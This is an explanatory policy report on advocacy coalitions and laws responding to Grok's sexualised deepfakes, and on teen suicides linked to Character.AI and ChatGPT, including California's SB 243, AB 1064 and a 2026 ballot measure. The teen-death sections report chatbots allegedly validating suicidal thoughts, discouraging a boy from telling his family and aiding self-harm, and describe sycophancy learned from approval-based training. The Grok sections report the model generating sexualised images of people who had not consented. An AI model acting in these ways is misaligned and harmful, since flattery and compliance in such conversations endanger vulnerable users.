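The first joint demand came on 15 August 2025, when the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and 14 other groups asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the spicy mode. Most were consumer, privacy and child-safety groups, but *CFA Renews Urgent Call for Enforcement Against xAI* also names Encode AI and the Midas Project, a watchdog that checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The federation listed all 15 groups again when it renewed the request in January 2026, but only its director of AI and privacy, Ben Winters, signed the renewal, so the list doesn't show that the other groups were reacting to the mass undressing.

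On 14 January 2026 the women's group UltraViolet and 27 other organisations asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), the letter to Google, argues that the apps broke the store's rules, including a ban on apps that sexualise minors. The signatories included the Midas Project, as well as Equality Now and the National Organization for Women, both members of the 2024 Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not sign.

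The third demand went to the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for how federal agencies buy technology. Public Citizen had organised two letters in 2025 against the government's use of Grok, citing racist and false output as well as sexual images. Its *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), dated 2 February, asks the office to suspend use of Grok under a government-wide contract, investigate how Grok came to be included, and require disclosure of xAI's safety tests. Thirty organisations signed, many of them civil-rights and environmental groups, but AI ethics researchers also took part through DAIR, Gebru's institute.

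| Joint demand | Signatories | Groups concerned mainly with catastrophe | Groups working on both frontier AI and present harms | AI ethics research institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate Grok's image generator (August 2025) | 15 | 0 | 2 (Encode AI, the Midas Project) | 0 |
| Remove Grok and X from app stores (January 2026) | 28 | 0 | 1 (the Midas Project) | 0 |
| Suspend federal use of Grok (February 2026) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 (DAIR) |

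The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI signed none of the three demands, so on a strict count no catastrophic-risk group did. If Encode and the Midas Project are counted as catastrophic-risk groups, two signed the first demand, one signed the second and none signed the third. Even on that count, DAIR never signed the same demand as a catastrophic-risk group. The incident brought together consumer, women's and child-safety groups with a couple of organisations interested in frontier AI, mostly before the images became a scandal.

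### Indifference or division of labour

A missing signature is weak evidence of indifference, because organisers usually start with groups they already know and may not have asked the others. Catastrophic-risk advocates had also criticised xAI in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025, which grades companies on current harms as well as existential safety, gave xAI a D.

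They had good reason to be interested in the case. The Washington Post reported, citing internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A women's group can see the small team as the reason nobody stopped the undressing, while someone who fears a catastrophe can see that a frontier AI developer had assigned almost nobody to prevent major harm.

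Women's and child-safety groups may have taken the lead because they knew the victims and the law on sexual abuse, while catastrophic-risk groups have more to add on how to test a frontier model. That division of labour would be sensible, but it does not explain why catastrophic-risk groups' names are missing from the letters, since signing takes little effort. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned against the same kind of abuse in 2024, and Grok was a better example of developer negligence than any the campaign had then.

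The demands themselves probably explain more. None of them asked for a new duty on AI developers, which catastrophic-risk groups had wanted from the deepfake campaign. The app-store letter asked two companies to apply their existing rules to a third. The letter on federal use relied heavily on an executive order from President Trump that requires government AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral. An organisation that wants limits on every frontier developer gains little when one chatbot is removed from an app store or loses a government contract. This is closer to division of labour than to indifference, but victims' groups who suspected that catastrophic-risk groups' interest in 2024 had been tactical saw nothing on these lists to change their minds.

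How campaigners described the incident may have mattered less. The Consumer Federation of America told regulators that this was no case of "AI gone rogue" and blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company". That description rules out a machine escaping control, but a catastrophic-risk advocate who blames reckless developers could accept it. Public Citizen moved closer to the concerns of catastrophic-risk advocates. In its *New Letter Warns Next Grok ‘Mistake’ Could Be Leaked National Security Files*, its advocate J.B. Branch warned that Grok now had access to classified documents and that its next failure could compromise national security. Yet neither Encode nor the Midas Project signed that letter.

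### Congress and the states

The US Senate acted first. On 13 January 2026 it unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act in response to the uproar, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). The act would let victims sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares sexual deepfakes of them, or who asks for one and receives it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* puts damages at $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

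The House had still not voted on the DEFIANCE Act by early December. Speaker Mike Johnson told The Independent in January that he was "certainly in favor of it", but Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the two members leading the bill in the House, said the Judiciary Committee was holding it up, the Riverfront Times reported. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). The digital-rights group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House breaks in December without voting. The group backs the bill because its narrow wording protects lawful speech. Critics said the Take It Down Act lacked such wording.

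The narrow wording also limits what the bill could do about Grok. It does not change platforms' existing legal immunity. A woman whose photograph Grok altered could sue the user who typed the request. To win against xAI, she would probably have to persuade a court that the company itself had knowingly made the picture.

The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the Take It Down Act with warning letters. It had sent them to a dozen websites by 20 May 2026, a day after the removal duty took effect, according to Newsroom America. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures may fall outside it. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had taken over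 xAI, put Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its filing to go public.

State officials have gone further than federal ones. California opened an investigation on 14 January, and nine days later 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would stop the images and remove those already online, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

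SpaceX replied that the offenders had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent" its safeguards, and that it had then promptly tightened them. In July xAI had sued one of its own users. Like the comparison with Photoshop in 2024, this defence puts the blame on the user. It is less convincing because Common Sense Media's testers needed no special skill to get past the safeguards. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users stated that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

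Minnesota banned nudification tools, and xAI sued in July to have the law struck down. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Musk or Grok but considers the ban far too broad and probably unconstitutional on free-speech grounds.

### Britain and the European Union

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X had changed its systems to keep pornography from children and from users who had not verified their age. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final ruling.

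The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although it was part of X's service or closely tied to it, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on nudification tools began to apply that week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before enforcing the existing one.

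## Teenagers' deaths linked to chatbots and California's 2025 bills

In 2024 and 2025, two American families sued chatbot companies after their teenage sons, who had confided in chatbots, died by suicide. It is harder for a company to blame a child who has died than a user who asked its AI for sexual images of someone else. The first death helped prompt a California bill on companion chatbots, which can maintain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. The second lawsuit was filed while the legislature was deciding between that bill and a stricter one. Child-safety groups and Encode, which has ties to both sides of the AI debate, campaigned together for the stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it.

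### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. For months he had been talking to a character on Character.AI, a service where people create chatbots with their own personalities, and he had come to treat it as a romantic partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports her claims that the company used addictive design and inappropriate subject matter to lure her son in, and that the chatbot encouraged him in the last moments of his life.

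Padilla, who wrote the first of the two California bills, described the chatbot as unable to respond with empathy. But the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis of the other bill, reproduces an exchange in which the chatbot simulated plenty of feeling. When Sewell mentioned suicide, it objected in character, as a lover who could not bear to lose him. Nothing in the exchange directed him to a parent or a crisis line.

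Character Technologies, which runs the service, argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

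Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. He had been using ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant, not a companion. His parents allege that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family, gave him information about methods and helped him draft a note. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

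OpenAI's figure supports the Raines as much as it supports the company, because if it is right, the safeguard worked more than 100 times and the conversation continued anyway. AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), a database copy of the stricter bill, includes a related legislative finding that safety measures become less effective in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly. Both conditions are likely when a teenager confides in a chatbot for months.

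OpenAI has since faced many more lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs sued the company in one week of October 2026. The states filed separately, but they shared lawyers and their complaints had long passages in common. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that had supported the stricter California bill, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

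### Why a chatbot might go along with a suicidal user

California legislative staff pointed to a fault they called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please its user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) traces it to training. Companies reward a model for responses that people like in the moment, and because people tend to like agreement, the model learns to agree even when that is dangerous. The committee cites an experiment in which a chatbot told a fictional taxi driver who was trying to give up methamphetamine that he needed a little to get through the week. It also mentions a 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI partly withdrew after four days because the model had become too flattering.

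AI safety researchers would recognise this as a small failure of alignment, since the training rewarded approval and the model learned to give answers that won approval instead of answers that were good for the user. Child-safety groups described the same behaviour as a business decision, and in their letters supporting the stricter bill they called the harm the direct result of design choices by companies that simulate intimacy and put market share before children. The two explanations are compatible, since both put the fault in how the company built the product and neither depends on whether a chatbot could ever escape human control.

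Pressure on the companies grew quickly in the late summer of 2025. CalMatters (2025) reported that Meta's leaked internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission announced an inquiry into seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, and ordered them to hand over information about their safety practices. California's legislature gave final approval to Senator Steve Padilla's bill the same day, according to his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. The next week, parents of children whose deaths had been linked to chatbots testified before the US Senate.

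Common Sense Media found that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025, and that over half used them regularly. About a third of users reported negative experiences, such as feeling uncomfortable with something the chatbot did.

### The two bills

Padilla's bill, SB 243, passed the state Senate 28 to 5 in June 2025, before the Raines sued. Garcia appeared with Padilla at a press conference and testified for the bill at several hearings. The July version would have required companion chatbots to notify users that they were talking to a machine at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that. Operators, the companies that offer these chatbots, would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that gambling machines use to keep people playing. They would also have had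 to undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary of the results.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the rival bill, AB 1064, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. The original version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), was much broader. It followed the European Union's AI Act in sorting products by risk. A nine-member state board would have written the rules for any AI system that children were highly likely to use. Developers would have had to register their products, assess their risks, report incidents and pay for independent audits. The board would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they could foreseeably cause harmful emotional attachment. Software that graded pupils or aimed advertisements at children would have needed assessments before and after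 release.

According to *AB 1064*, a fact sheet by the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, amendments removed the board, the audits and the risk assessments, and cut the projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands. Further amendments on 5 September removed protections for whistleblowers and limits on training AI with children's data. By then the bill covered only companion chatbots.

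The table compares SB 243 as enacted (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025) with AB 1064 as it reached the governor (AGORA).

| Provision | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Everyone, with extra duties towards users the operator knows are minors | Under-18s only |
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for some customer-service, video-game and smart-speaker products | Those that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue |
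| Disclosure | Notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | None |
| Break reminders | At least every three hours for known minors | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing such content, including referral to crisis services | Chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images, and against directly telling a known minor to engage in explicit conduct | Chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of erotic or explicit interactions |
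| Flattery and engagement | None | Chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of putting validation above accuracy or the child's safety, or engagement above its safeguards |
| Other listed harms | None | Encouraging violence, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or crime; offering therapy without professional supervision; discouraging a child from seeking help |
| Reports to the state | Annual, from July 2027 | None |
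| Outside audits | None | None |
| Enforcement by officials | None specified | Attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation |
| Private right of action | Injured users can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Harmed children or their parents can recover actual and punitive damages |

An operator can comply with SB 243 by posting notices and following a protocol, even if its chatbot sometimes still behaves badly. AB 1064 would have required the operator to keep the chatbot away from minors until the chatbot could no longer foreseeably do anything on the bill's list of prohibited behaviors. The Future of Life Institute wanted a similar burden of proof for advanced general-purpose AI.

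The difference between the bills would have mattered in both boys' cases. Garcia complains in her suit of sexualised written conversations. SB 243's clause on sexual content covers images and direct statements that a minor should engage in explicit conduct, so a lot of written role-play seems to fall outside it. AB 1064 would have covered that role-play. Garcia welcomed SB 243 when it became law and said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. But the law only requires a protocol for preventing such content, and it leaves courts to decide what protocol is adequate.

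How much SB 243 would have changed in Adam's case depends largely on what "preventing" means. The Assembly's privacy committee noted in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts and routinely referred users to crisis services. If a court accepted referrals as enough, SB 243 would have required little more of OpenAI than what the company says it was already doing. AB 1064 addressed what the Raines allege ChatGPT did between the referrals, such as encouraging self-harm and discouraging a child from seeking help from an appropriate adult. According to the legislature's analysis of AB 1064, the bill's definition included the version of ChatGPT that Adam used.

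AB 1064 would not have required operators to determine users' ages until January 2027. Before then, an operator would have broken the bill's rules only if it actually knew that the user was a child. SB 243 applies the same knowledge test to its extra protections for minors, and the test does not become stricter later.

### Who supported which bill

The alliance of child-safety and AI safety groups formed behind AB 1064. The legislative record does not support crediting the alliance with SB 243, which was author-sponsored, meaning Padilla put it forward himself and no outside organisation sponsored it. Later accounts could easily make that mistake because SB 243 is the bill that passed.

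In mid-July SB 243 had eight registered supporters, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025). They included Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. Encode was not among them. EFF and the main industry associations opposed the bill.

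On 4 September Padilla accepted amendments that removed the audits, limited the three-hourly reminders to known minors and exempted some products. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) cites two people briefed on the matter as saying that Governor Gavin Newsom's office was consulted on the changes. Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight and the paediatricians withdrew their support within days. The paediatricians warned that the bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected. Mothers Against Media Addiction, another advocacy group, also withdrew its support and blamed "dirty tricks" by the industry.

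Tech Oversight gave its reasons in a letter to Padilla dated 7 September (Haworth (2025), *SB 243*). It objected to weaker notices and protections for minors, exemptions that suited the industry, the removal of the audits, and the wait until July 2027 for the first reports. The complaint about exemptions is overstated, because the law exempts a video-game chatbot only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything else unrelated to the game, and a smart speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship nor is likely to provoke an emotional response.

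The complaint about audits is stronger. The privacy committee had defended audits as a way to stop companies from "grading their own homework", and without them the state will depend on operators' reports about themselves. Those reports also became less useful. The July version would have required operators to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have revealed dangerous products. The enacted version instead requires them to report how often they referred users to crisis services.

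Both bills had lost their audits, so that loss cannot fully explain why these groups preferred AB 1064. AB 1064 still banned the worst behaviour and carried penalties large enough for companies to notice. It was also the only one of the two weakened bills that could have kept a dangerous chatbot away from minors altogether.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) lists 23 registered supporters of AB 1064 as of 8 September. Most worked on children's safety, health or education. The list also included the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group concerned with rights and democracy, and Encode, which had not been among the supporters of the broader bill in April. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) quotes Encode's vice president of public policy,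 Adam Billen, who named both boys and argued that AI could become far more dangerous for children than social media had been. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

| Organisation | SB 243 in July 2025 | SB 243 after the September amendments | AB 1064 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Supported | Withdrew support | Sponsored |
| Tech Oversight California | Supported | Withdrew support | Supported |
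| American Academy of Pediatrics, California | Supported | Withdrew support | Supported |
| Encode | Not listed | Not listed | Supported |
| Transparency Coalition | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Opposed | Opposed | Not listed |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Came to support it | Opposed |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |

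The official lists of SB 243's supporters and opponents need some correction. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the last analysis of the bill, lists only three supporters. It omits the Transparency Coalition, a group that wants more disclosure from AI companies, although the coalition thanked Padilla when the bill passed and again when Newsom signed it. It also lists the Computer & Communications Industry Association as an opponent, but CalMatters reports that the group eventually supported the bill. The analysis also includes EFF's objection to a clause on unpredictable rewards that was no longer in the bill.

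EFF's other objection still applied. It argued that a duty to respond to talk of suicide regulates speech by its content, so courts would apply strict scrutiny, and that the word "protocol" was too vague for a law with civil penalties. Child-safety groups thought the suicide provisions were too weak, while EFF thought they were too broad to be constitutional. Victims' groups and civil-liberties groups had divided in the same way over removing deepfakes.

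The alliance behind AB 1064 was uneven. A child-safety group started and led the campaign, and Encode, the only link between the two sides, joined it. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI do not appear on the committee lists for either bill, nor do DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League.

### Why Newsom signed one and vetoed the other

Both bills passed easily, SB 243 by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, and AB 1064 by 60 to 8 and 31 to 6. The authors had voted for each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. Nearly 70 organisations, including the California Catholic Conference, asked him to sign AB 1064, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supported it, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025).

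Industry groups lobbied hard against AB 1064. Lima-Strong found that the American Innovators Network, a coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads about California politics in three months. More than two dozen of the ads attacked the bill, warning that it would harm classrooms. Two trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Common Sense Media reported about $94,000, though these totals include lobbying on other bills.

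On 13 October Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He said of SB 243 that California would not stand by while companies continued "without necessary limits and accountability". New York's governor had signed a similar measure in May, as part of the state budget, requiring AI companions to respond to talk of suicide and to tell users they were dealing with AI. Padilla nevertheless called SB 243 the first law of its kind in the nation, and CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* repeated the claim. The article also noted that Newsom was defying White House pressure to leave the technology alone.

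In his veto message, Newsom supported the aim of AB 1064 but warned that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether. He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely and judge what it produces, which they cannot do if the law bars them from using it. He pointed to SB 243 as the foundation for another bill the following year.

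The message closely followed the industry's argument. The trade associations had claimed that no general-purpose model could meet the bill's standard, because any model might foreseeably put a user's beliefs ahead of the facts. They asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. Weight-loss advice that is harmless to most people could encourage an eating disorder in someone whose illness the model has no information about.

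These examples expose a fault in the clause on validation, but they don't show that the bill would have amounted to a ban. AB 1064 covered a chatbot only if it remembered earlier sessions, asked unprompted questions about feelings, and kept up a personal dialogue. A company could have turned off memory on minors' accounts and still offered homework help. In Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), Bauer-Kahan said the bill would still have allowed educational tools. Newsom could reasonably reply that companies facing $25,000 per violation and punitive damages might find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to redesign the product. But he was predicting how companies would behave, and he gave no evidence for the prediction in his message.

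Bauer-Kahan accused Newsom of siding with "Big Tech" over bereaved families. Lima-Strong reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, thanked Newsom. Common Sense Media promised to try again, which led in 2026 to a proposed ballot measure and then to another bill by Padilla, SB 1119.

### Whether child safety leads to wider rules

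Catastrophic-risk advocates have a reason to support laws like AB 1064 even if chatbots for teenagers are not their main concern. Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, argues this in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. Manufacturers have to test a new car seat before parents can use it, and a seat that fails can't be used. Weiss thinks AI models should be tested the same way. A company that has to look for ways its model could harm a child, and fix them before release, could use the same routine to check whether the model might help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control.

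Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, gives a second reason in the same article. She argues that adults are also open to flattery and manipulation, so everyone benefits if companies have to build chatbots that do not exploit children. She prefers rules on product design to rules on particular harms, because design rules can also deal with risks nobody has thought of yet. Child safety is also popular. Transformer cites polls in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector, and 78% of Britons wanted safety checks before AI products reach children.

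The car-seat comparison fits the original AB 1064 much better than the bill Newsom vetoed, because a car seat has to pass a defined test. The original would have created auditors and a board to set their standards, but the final version only required a safe product and dropped the means of checking it. Weiss prefers the original for this reason. The audits would have looked for harm to a child's health, privacy or education, so a model could pass them all and still be able to help with a weapon. Parts of the original might have carried over to catastrophic risks, including trained auditors, a duty to report incidents, and the principle that developers test a product before selling it.

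Two critics think that rules for children are the wrong place to start, for different reasons. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but worried about a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk, that could pull companies in several directions and still leave some dangers uncovered. He would prefer federal requirements for frontier companies to disclose their safety practices and have them audited, with risks to children included. He does not claim that child safety takes attention from other risks.

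*AI & Child Safety*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes the suicides as a rare moment when the public and politicians care enough about AI to act. Leicht fears that a narrow law would waste it. He expects age limits to fail, as they have for social media and pornography, because children lie about their age or move to less careful services. Once such a law exists, he argues, a company can answer any new tragedy by saying that the system worked and that the child or the parents got round it, and politicians can say that they have dealt with the problem. The suicides would then no longer draw public attention to the larger question of how to govern machines that become very good at persuading people.

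Leicht suspected that AI companies would lobby for narrow rules for this reason. What happened in California partly supports his suspicion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress came to support SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064 after winning concessions. But TechNet and the American Innovators Network opposed both bills, so the industry had no single plan to accept a weak law to avoid a strong one.

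His argument about lost momentum has less support. Like the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, it assumes that people have a fixed amount of attention. SB 243 did not end the pressure for stricter rules on children's chatbots, which Common Sense Media and Newsom himself both promised to pursue. It also did not prevent legislation on frontier AI in the same session. Newsom had already signed SB 53, a separate law on large AI developers, when he signed SB 243 (California Governor's Office, 2025).

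But Weiss's hope did not come true in California in 2025 either. AB 1064 included a general testing system in April, before the Raines sued and Meta's rules leaked. By September, when public concern was much greater, the bill covered only one kind of product. Supporters said the change focused the bill on the most urgent harms, and it also made the bill cheaper. The deaths helped a bill on companion chatbots pass the legislature, as Bauer-Kahan said, but they did not bring back the audits that would have been most useful to people worried about frontier AI.

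## The 2026 ballot measure with OpenAI and the law that replaced it

A week after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Californians can put a proposed law on the ballot if enough people sign a petition for it. The group's founder, James Steyer, had just accused the technology lobby of killing the bill, in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. That lobby included OpenAI, whose lobbyists had actively opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

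OpenAI had a rival measure by late December (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CalMatters reported that it mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Each measure provided that if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect, so Common Sense Media's measure could have won a majority and still lost to OpenAI's.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media's announcement (2026), the measure would require companies to work out which users were children, stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them, give parents controls, and assess the risks every year. Independent auditors would check for dangers to children and report to the state's attorney general. *OpenAI and kids' safety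 advocates team up on California ballot measure* (Axios, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media gave up a provision in its own proposal that let families sue, so only the attorney general could enforce the merged measure.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that a company needs such trust to keep its "societal license" to operate. Common Sense Media's Steyer said he would use whatever route got protections for children into law. Bauer-Kahan welcomed the partnership but insisted that the legislature still had its own job to do. Padilla wanted a public process open to everyone with a stake.

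### The disputed clauses

The critics made their case in a 4 February letter to the chairs of four legislative committees. Its eight signatories came from child-safety and technology-accountability groups, including Tech Oversight California and the Transparency Coalition, which had supported AB 1064 alongside Common Sense Media a few months earlier. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) reviewed the measure section by section and objected most strongly to its definition of harm, its limits on lawsuits, its secret audits and the difficulty of changing it later.

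The measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, and excluded mental and emotional distress. A boy who dropped his friends for a chatbot that claimed to love him would not have met this definition unless he was also physically injured. Common Sense Media could point to the separate ban on creating emotional dependence, which did not mention injury. Bennett and colleagues thought the definition applied throughout the measure and left many of its duties largely unenforceable.

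The measure gave families no right to sue under its rules. The attorney general could seek $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct, compared with $25,000 under AB 1064. Critics read these penalties as applying only to breaches of procedure, not to injuries a product caused. The measure also appeared to ban class actions over AI harm to children under any law, and it ruled out claims under California's unfair business practices statute.

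An individual case like the Raines' could probably have gone ahead under other laws. Class actions matter more when a company wrongs many children in a small way, for example by misusing their data, and no single family has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. The sponsors answered that the attorney general would investigate companies and fine them. That is a weak substitute for private suits because it relies on one office to find violations, and the fines were small for a company of OpenAI's size.

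The attorney general would have received the audit reports but could have published only common findings, without identifying the companies, so parents would not have learned which chatbot had failed. Common Sense Media reasonably presented the audits as one of the measure's strengths, since neither SB 243 nor the final AB 1064 required any. Some critics also proved willing to accept secrecy, as four of the eight groups later supported SB 1119 at a stage when it too kept audit reports confidential.

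If voters had passed the measure, the legislature could have changed it only by a two-thirds vote, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. John Bennett, who leads the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that lawmakers might then be unable to respond to new dangers within a year or two. Ballotpedia describes the measure as a change to ordinary state law, but early reports made it sound more rigid by calling it a constitutional amendment, and Padilla objected on that ground. According to Ballotpedia, California voters must approve any change to a voter-approved law unless the law waives that rule, so the two-thirds clause was looser than the default.

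SB 1119 later passed both houses with far more than two-thirds of the vote, which suggests that the two-thirds requirement was the lesser obstacle. The requirement to further the measure's purposes might have caused more trouble, because a company could have argued in court that letting families sue contradicted a law designed to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

Some of the other objections were weaker. Bennett and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, as a non-profit, would probably escape the privacy rules, but the company had moved its commercial business into a for-profit corporation in October 2025. They also feared that an exemption for systems that businesses use solely for commercial purposes might cover ChatGPT. That reading is strained, because teenagers use ChatGPT at home and Common Sense Media had named it as an example of what the measure covered. The exemption for video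 games closely resembled one already in SB 243.

Their criticism of the rule on warning parents was better founded. A company would have had to alert a parent only if its system determined that the child "will" suffer severe harm, which no chatbot can predict with certainty. The company could also have stayed silent if it reasonably believed that a warning was not in the child's best interest. Such an exception makes sense because some children are in danger from their parents, but the measure offered no guidance on how a company should decide.

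Common Sense Media responded to the letter by saying that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it. OpenAI did not comment in time for LAist's article. Neither sponsor answered the letter point by point.

### Why the child-safety groups split

Bennett's first complaint was that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying with Bauer-Kahan for a strong law. Bennett was also puzzled by the tactics. Campaigners usually file a very strong ballot measure and use it to win concessions from the legislature, but this one contained concessions before the bargaining began.

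The sponsors needed 546,651 valid signatures and had planned to start collecting them in February. In a joint statement on 12 February, Encode and the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the measure. They promised to oppose any bill that copied it, arguing that industry should not write its own rules on protecting children.

On 18 March, a larger group of more than two dozen organisations wrote to OpenAI, asking it to withdraw the measure completely. The signatories included Encode, the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). According to EPIC (2026), they noted that at least seven families had sued over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, and that by OpenAI's own figures more than a million users a week discussed suicide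 with it. They believed this record disqualified the company from writing the rules.

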